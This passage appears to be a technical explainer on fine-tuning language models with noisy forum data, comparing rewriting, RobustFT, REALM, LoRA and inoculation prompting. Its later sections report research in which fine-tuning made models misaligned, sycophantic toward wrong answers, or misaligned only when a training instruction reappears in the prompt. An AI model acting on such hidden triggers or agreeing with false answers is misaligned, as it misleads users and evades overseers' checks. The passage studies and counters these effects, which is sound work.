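For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 60 percent of the 48,006 problems needed only the first step, 24 percent needed the second and 16 percent kept the reference solution. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks. It includes Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), which multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model gives it, so very unlikely tokens have almost no influence.

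| Model | Before fine-tuning | SFT | Rewriting, then SFT | DFT | Rewriting, then DFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.7 | 23.2 | 30.3 | 36.6 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.4 | 11.4 | 19.1 | 22.5 | 24.1 |

SFT on the reference solutions made Llama worse at maths, while SFT on the rewritten ones made it better. But DFT on the reference solutions beat SFT on the rewritten ones for both models, and it doesn't require generating new solutions.

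The second step is the most relevant to forum comments, because a comment gives the model something to retell. It was also the less effective kind of rewriting. For Qwen, the average log-probability of a whole solution rose from −184 to −83 when the model solved the problem unaided, but only from −281 to −259 when it retold the reference. (Values closer to zero mean more probable text, though shorter solutions also score higher.)

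Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, offer an explanation. A retold solution may be probable when the prompt contains the reference, but SFT pairs it with the question alone. They therefore used reinforcement learning to train a separate rewriter, a LoRA adapter on the original model. For each problem, the rewriter produces ten versions of the solution, and each version receives the reward

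$$r=c+c\,(\lambda_1 a+\lambda_2 d)$$

Here $c$ is 1 if the final answer is correct and a judge model accepts the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The score $a$ rises with the probability of the text under the original model given only the question, and $d$ is higher for versions that differ in meaning from the others. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ weight these two scores. Because $c$ multiplies both, a fluent but wrong version scores 0.

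The trained rewriter then rewrote each solution in a new set of 50,000 problems once, and the researchers kept the original wherever the rewrite failed the check. The next table shows how many points each model's average scores changed after SFT. The *Mind the Gap* columns show results with that method's rewriting but without its change to the loss.

| Model | Maths: original text | Maths: *Mind the Gap* | Maths: trained rewriter | General: original text | General: *Mind the Gap* | General: trained rewriter |
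| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | +3.0 | +0.5 | +2.7 | −4.7 | −2.9 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.9 | +1.4 | +2.2 | −8.0 | −4.8 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | +4.8 | +4.0 | +5.9 | −7.8 | −6.1 | −3.0 |

The trained rewriter prevented 60 to 75 percent of the loss in general ability and kept most or all of the gain in maths. When Wang and colleagues removed $a$, the part of the reward that favours text that is probable given the question alone, the 3B model's general score fell from 43.2 to 39.4.

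For the 3B model, training the rewriter took 38 GPU-hours, rewriting the data took 1.5, and the final fine-tuning took 6. The same rewriter can be reused for other subjects. After training only on maths, it rewrote medical exam answers. A model fine-tuned on those rewrites scored 63.9 on medical questions and lost 2 points of general ability, while one fine-tuned on the original answers scored 64.8 and lost almost 10.

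Neither team used social-media text or counted garbled answers. Both needed to know the correct answer, and forum questions rarely come with one. Someone rewriting comments would have to check both that the new version gives the same advice as the old one and that the advice is true. A faithful rewrite of the false warning about toxins would still be false, and its smoother wording might make the error harder to spot. Rewriting also removes slang, which is a problem if the model is supposed to sound like the forum.

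### Correcting suspect answers

RobustFT, the 2024 method by Luo and colleagues, tries to repair false answers without a reference solution. It works as follows:

1. The model answers each training question directly, then again after several rounds of reasoning and self-criticism.
2. A checker compares these two answers with the one in the dataset. If they are consistent, the example counts as clean, and otherwise as suspect.
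3. For each suspect example, the model answers again with a few similar clean examples in its prompt.
4. A reviewing step combines this answer with the reasoned one from step 1 to make a new target.
5. The program keeps the half of the new targets for which the model was most confident in its step 3 answer, and adds them to the clean examples.

The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B when 30 or 70 percent of the original training answers were wrong. In the "own answers" column, the model trained on answers it had written, regardless of the dataset's answers.

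| Test | Before fine-tuning | SFT, 30% | SFT, 70% | Own answers | RobustFT, 30% | RobustFT, 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.3 | 59.5 | 37.3 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 72.0 | 66.4 | 32.8 | 71.8 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| FPB (financial texts) | 75.5 | 79.7 | 34.9 | 82.8 | 84.4 | 76.2 |

RobustFT prevented nearly all the damage from wrong answers, but its gains over the untuned model were modest. On the financial texts with 70 percent noise, ignoring the dataset's answers worked better than RobustFT. Another table in the paper gives a different RobustFT score for this test, 73.2, which would put it below the untuned model.

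Luo and colleagues also tested a method closer to deletion, in which the model selected the examples to train on. With 70 percent noise, this raised MMLU accuracy from 37.3 to 44.0 but lowered PubMedQA accuracy from 32.8 to 22.6. RobustFT, which repairs the answers, did far better on both tests. This isn't quite a fair test of deletion, because RobustFT also had a more elaborate way of finding errors. Training only on the examples that its checker accepted would show how much the repairs add.

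The method's main risk is that a model can repeat the same mistake. If Llama wrongly classified the sourdough starter as dead, the checker would flag the correct reply, and later steps might replace it with the model's mistake. Forum replies are also harder to compare than exam answers because two good replies to the same post may recommend different things.

### Giving less weight to unreliable people

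Another option is to keep every label and learn whose labels to trust. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, do this for tasks with a fixed list of $K$ possible labels. They treat each label as a mixture of the model's prediction and a random guess:

$$P(y\mid Q,i)=\beta_i\,p(y\mid Q)+\frac{1-\beta_i}{K}$$

Here $p(y\mid Q)$ is the probability that the model gives label $y$ for text $Q$, and $\beta_i$, between 0 and 1, is the reliability of person $i$. Training adjusts the model and every $\beta_i$ together to make the observed labels as probable as possible. It uses only the observed labels and a record of who supplied each one, so no label has to be known to be correct.

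Differentiating the logarithm of this mixture shows how much each label influences the model. Compared with ordinary SFT, its pull shrinks by the factor

$$w=\frac{\beta_i\,p}{\beta_i\,p+(1-\beta_i)/K}$$

With two possible labels, if a person with $\beta_i=0.9$ chooses a label that the model gives a probability of 0.9, $w$ is 0.94, but if the model gives that label a probability of 0.01, $w$ is 0.15. For a person with $\beta_i=0.1$, the corresponding weights are 0.17 and 0.002. REALM therefore down-weights surprising labels even from reliable people, much as the entropy-weighted loss down-weights confident conflicts.

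The researchers tested it on real labels from crowd workers and trained raters. The table shows the accuracy of Flan-T5, a 250-million-parameter model, when each text had one label.

| Texts and labels | SFT | REALM | SFT on correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments, personal attack or not | 84.7 | 92.4 | 96.3 |
| Wikipedia comments, toxic, neutral or healthy | 63.7 | 67.8 | 74.4 |
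| Film reviews, positive or negative | 84.2 | 87.0 | 90.8 |
| Reddit comments, seven emotion categories | 62.1 | 62.5 | 70.2 |

These datasets suit the method unusually well because Ghiasvand and colleagues kept only the labels from the most and least accurate annotators. REALM made almost no difference on the Reddit comments, where the trained raters were about equally reliable.

REALM can't yet train a model to write replies, because a random guess needs a fixed list of alternatives and a free-text reply has none. Treating each Reddit user as a labeller would also be difficult, since many users would have too few comments in the data to estimate their reliability. REALM is better suited to training a filter. If volunteers label a few thousand comments as useful or useless, it could estimate how reliable each volunteer is. The largest model tested had 780 million parameters, which is enough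 for a filter.

### How far LoRA resists memorising errors

LoRA can give some protection against bad examples without anyone having to identify them. At rank $r$, it can change each weight matrix in at most $r$ independent directions. A pattern that thousands of examples share may need only a few of these directions, while thousands of unrelated mistakes must all fit within the same $r$. According to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kim and Lee found LoRA more robust than full fine-tuning with 20 to 60 percent label noise and gave this explanation.

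In practice, the space may not be very limited. The same study's Llama-2 models for labelling reviews used rank 32 on seven matrices in every layer, or about 80 million trainable parameters for 10,000 binary labels, so the rank alone can't have prevented memorisation. The run that fell to 27.2 percent accuracy with 40 percent of labels flipped was one of these LoRA runs. The SFT models in the RobustFT experiments also used LoRA, and their accuracy still dropped sharply.

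Even a very low rank doesn't protect against errors that follow a pattern. A single rank-1 adapter was enough to make Qwen-14B misaligned after training on harmful advice, and a hostile tone shared by many comments is also a pattern. LoRA doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliar wording either. Wu and colleagues used it to train models on human solutions, and the models still forgot a great deal. *Towards Robust Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Federated Learning* describes LoRA-type methods as especially vulnerable to label noise when many devices train a shared model on different data. A hobbyist's single machine is a different setting, but this vulnerability is another reason not to treat LoRA as a general defence.

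### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad reply unchanged but adds an instruction to the prompt during fine-tuning, telling the model to show the unwanted trait, such as rudeness. When users later prompt the model without that instruction, it shows the trait less than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) wrote one of the two papers that introduced the method under the name *Inoculation Prompting*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, though often still in capitals. In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. When they added the instruction to only the Spanish half, the model later reliably answered in French.

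Someone could apply the second experiment's method to a mixed thread by adding "Write a rude reply" to the prompts for hostile comments and leaving the other prompts alone. The model would still train on the advice in the rude comments, but would be less likely to become rude by default.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. Suppose a polite model gives the last word of "try reading any guide, genius" a probability of 0.001, but gives it 0.3 when asked for an insulting reply. The loss on that word falls from 6.9 to 1.2. To test this, they taught Qwen2.5-7B to associate invented personas with traits, such as "Alice" with writing in capitals. An instruction that relied on such an association worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned that association.

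The method also reduced emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced it for three datasets, including insecure code, although the models still wrote insecure code. An instruction describing a model whose code often contains a subtle error also worked for the insecure code dataset, but a version that didn't mention errors did not.

The Change My View experiment by Wichers and colleagues is the closest of these tests to training on scraped comments, because its training targets were real Reddit replies. Asking for "a very mean and disrespectful response" reduced hostility more than asking for "a harassing response", while asking for text that would trigger a moderation system didn't work. The successful instructions also made the replies slightly more persuasive, as rated by the judge model.

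Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In a test of whether a model agrees with users' wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Inoculation can also do harm when the data doesn't contain the bad trait. Adding an inoculation instruction to non-toxic Reddit replies made the model worse at following instructions, which is a reason to label only the hostile comments.

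The unwanted trait can also come back. *Conditional misalignment* tested inoculation on insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler and obvious lies. In all three, the model behaved well on ordinary prompts but could become misaligned when the prompt contained the training instruction. Harmless instructions in a similar form could have the same effect, even if they meant the opposite. A forum model inoculated with "Write a rude reply" should therefore also be tested on prompts such as "Write a kind reply" before use. The problem was smaller when the model itself had generated the training answers, so rewriting might make inoculation more reliable.

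Neither inoculation paper tested whether the method prevents garbled output. If surprising words cause the garbling, the method might help. A quick first check, before training, is to compare the average loss on the hostile comments with and without the instruction. If the losses are about the same, the instruction isn't making the comments less surprising.

### Choosing between repair and deletion

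The methods address different causes of damage, so their usefulness depends on which explanation of collapse is right.

| Method | Extra work | Cause of damage it addresses | Main unknown for scraped comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | Running filters | Whatever faults the filters detect | Whether it prevents collapse |
| Rewriting | Generating and checking new replies, and sometimes training a rewriter | Unfamiliar wording | Whether the advice survives when there is no answer key |
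| RobustFT | Generating several answers to each question | False answers | Whether a checker can compare open-ended advice |
| REALM | Recording who supplied each label | Labels from unreliable people | How to apply it to free-text replies |
| LoRA | None, and usually less computing than full fine-tuning | Memorised, scattered errors | Whether it prevents or delays garbling |
| Inoculation | Writing an instruction and finding the comments that need it | Hostile content, and perhaps surprising wording | Whether it reduces garbling |

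Deletion is still the best choice for "[deleted]", empty replies and remarks about missing photos, because they contain nothing useful. Deleting a false answer is also safer than correcting it, unless someone has a reliable source for the correction. Repair makes more sense for replies that are useful but rude. Inoculation takes the least effort to try and keeps the forum's style, while rewriting suits a project that wants the advice in a polite tone.

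Rewriting only the flagged comments would require generating fewer replies. With the *Mind the Gap* procedure, Qwen generated about 14 solutions per problem on average, so applying it to 10,000 comments could require 140,000 replies. Rewriting 1,000 useful but rude comments once each would require only 1,000 replies, plus the checks.

A fair comparison would start with one set of comments and train three models, one with the hostile replies deleted, one with them rewritten and one with them inoculated. The deletion run would have fewer examples, so it would need extra passes over the data or more good comments to reach the same number of training steps. Otherwise, that model might stay coherent only because it had trained less.
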